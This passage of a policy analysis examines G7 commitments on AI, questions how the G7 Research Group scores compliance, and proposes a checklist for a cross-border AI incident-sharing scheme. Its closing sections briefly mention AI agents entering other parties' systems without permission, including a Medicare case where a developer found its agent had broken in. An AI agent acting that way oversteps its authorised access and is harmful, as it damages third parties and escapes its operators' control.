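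The Trump administration has signed G7 texts on AI when they stressed the benefits. In *G7 AI Governance*, John Kirton (2025), who studies the G7 at the University of Toronto, counts 47 commitments in the leaders' 2025 statement on AI, which President Trump agreed to. Only eight recognised any risk, compared with 21 of 24 at the 2018 Charlevoix summit. Kirton describes Trump as "fully on board" both times, which is generous for 2018 because Trump quickly disowned that summit's main communiqué.

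European members went to Evian looking for checks on American dominance in AI, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). American officials will have little reason to promote incident sharing if they come to see it as one of those checks, but good reason if they see it as a way to learn sooner about attacks on American companies. The finance track is the most likely to continue, because the US Treasury helps run it and has said it wants closer practical cooperation.

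### The G7's record on its promises

The G7 Research Group, to which Kirton belongs, has scored members' compliance with their summit promises for decades. Average compliance is 92% for promises on AI and 78% across all subjects. Kirton concludes that what leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". The figures are a useful base rate, but they mean less than they appear to.

The researchers choose some of the hundreds of commitments made at each summit. For each one, they decide what would count as compliance and then look for evidence of what every member has done by about the time of the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The group averages these scores and converts the average to a percentage:

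percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

If four of the eight members (the EU counts as one) complied fully and four partly, the average would be 0.5 and the score 75%. If all eight complied only partly, the score would still be 50%. A score of 78% is roughly what members would get if slightly more than half of them complied fully each time and the rest partly, so it doesn't mean that they kept 78% of their promises.

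| Summit | AI commitments | Commitments scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | 1 | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | 1 | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | 1 | 100% |

The 92% therefore comes from four of the 32 commitments made at those summits. Some of the four were also easy to keep. At Biarritz the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways" to advance their work on AI, including by sharing research, which seems hard to fail at. The Charlevoix score is for retraining workers. At that summit the leaders also promised to invest in cybersecurity and to encourage better digital security in AI through voluntary codes and the sharing of good practice. Those promises are much closer to the subject of the October talks, but neither has a score in Kirton's table. He gives no separate average for cybersecurity, so there isn't a good base rate for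 promises about AI cyberattacks.

The scores also can't show whether a promise changed anything. A government that was going to pass a law anyway gets the same +1 as one that passed it because of the summit.

Strictly speaking, the October statement would get no score, because it contains no commitment to assess. The 78% is based on promises that leaders adopted, which are stronger than a chair's summary. A reasonable estimate of the chance that all the members fully carry out the October ideas would therefore start well below 78%, and lower still for any idea that needs a new budget or a new body.

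### A checklist for judging delivery

Since "a coordinated approach" could describe almost anything, a judgement about delivery needs more specific evidence.

| Item | What would count | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| A named contact in each member state | An office that answers day and night, with a deputy | A list of the people who attend meetings |
| An agreed definition of an incident | A written threshold that covers an AI agent entering somebody else's system without permission | A promise that national definitions will converge |
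| A tested message route | An unannounced weekend test, with the slowest member's reply time on record | An email to a shared inbox |
| A published exercise result | The date, the participants, one measured time and one weakness that members have since fixed | A statement that the exercise went well |
| A first shared report | A notice about a real incident that reached other members before the press did | A yearly summary of public cases |
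| A decision on the high-level group | A yes or a no; if yes, a chair, a mandate and someone who can convene it | Further discussion |

Members could draw up the list of contacts in a week and test it within a month, so they would have little excuse for not doing both by the 2027 summit. The definition will take longer, but members can start from the framework in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which lets countries describe incidents in the same way while keeping their own laws. The finance track is the obvious candidate to deliver the exercise result, provided that it publishes more than it did after its last exercise.

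Governments could complete the whole list and still be slow in a real incident. A useful extra measure of results would be the time between a developer discovering that its agent has broken in somewhere and the victim's national cybersecurity agency hearing about it. In the Medicare case, this took at least 34 days, from 12 August to 15 September. Even if the high-level group never met, a scheme that cut this time to three days would be a success.

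Outsiders won't be able to see all of this, because G7 governments will keep their contacts and most of their warnings secret. The governments could still publish how many notices they exchanged in a year and the median time the notices took to arrive, neither of which would help an attacker. Until they do, members of parliament can question their own governments. Collins's question was too broad to get a useful answer. A specific question would be harder to avoid, such as which office would receive a warning from Japan at three o'clock on a Sunday morning.
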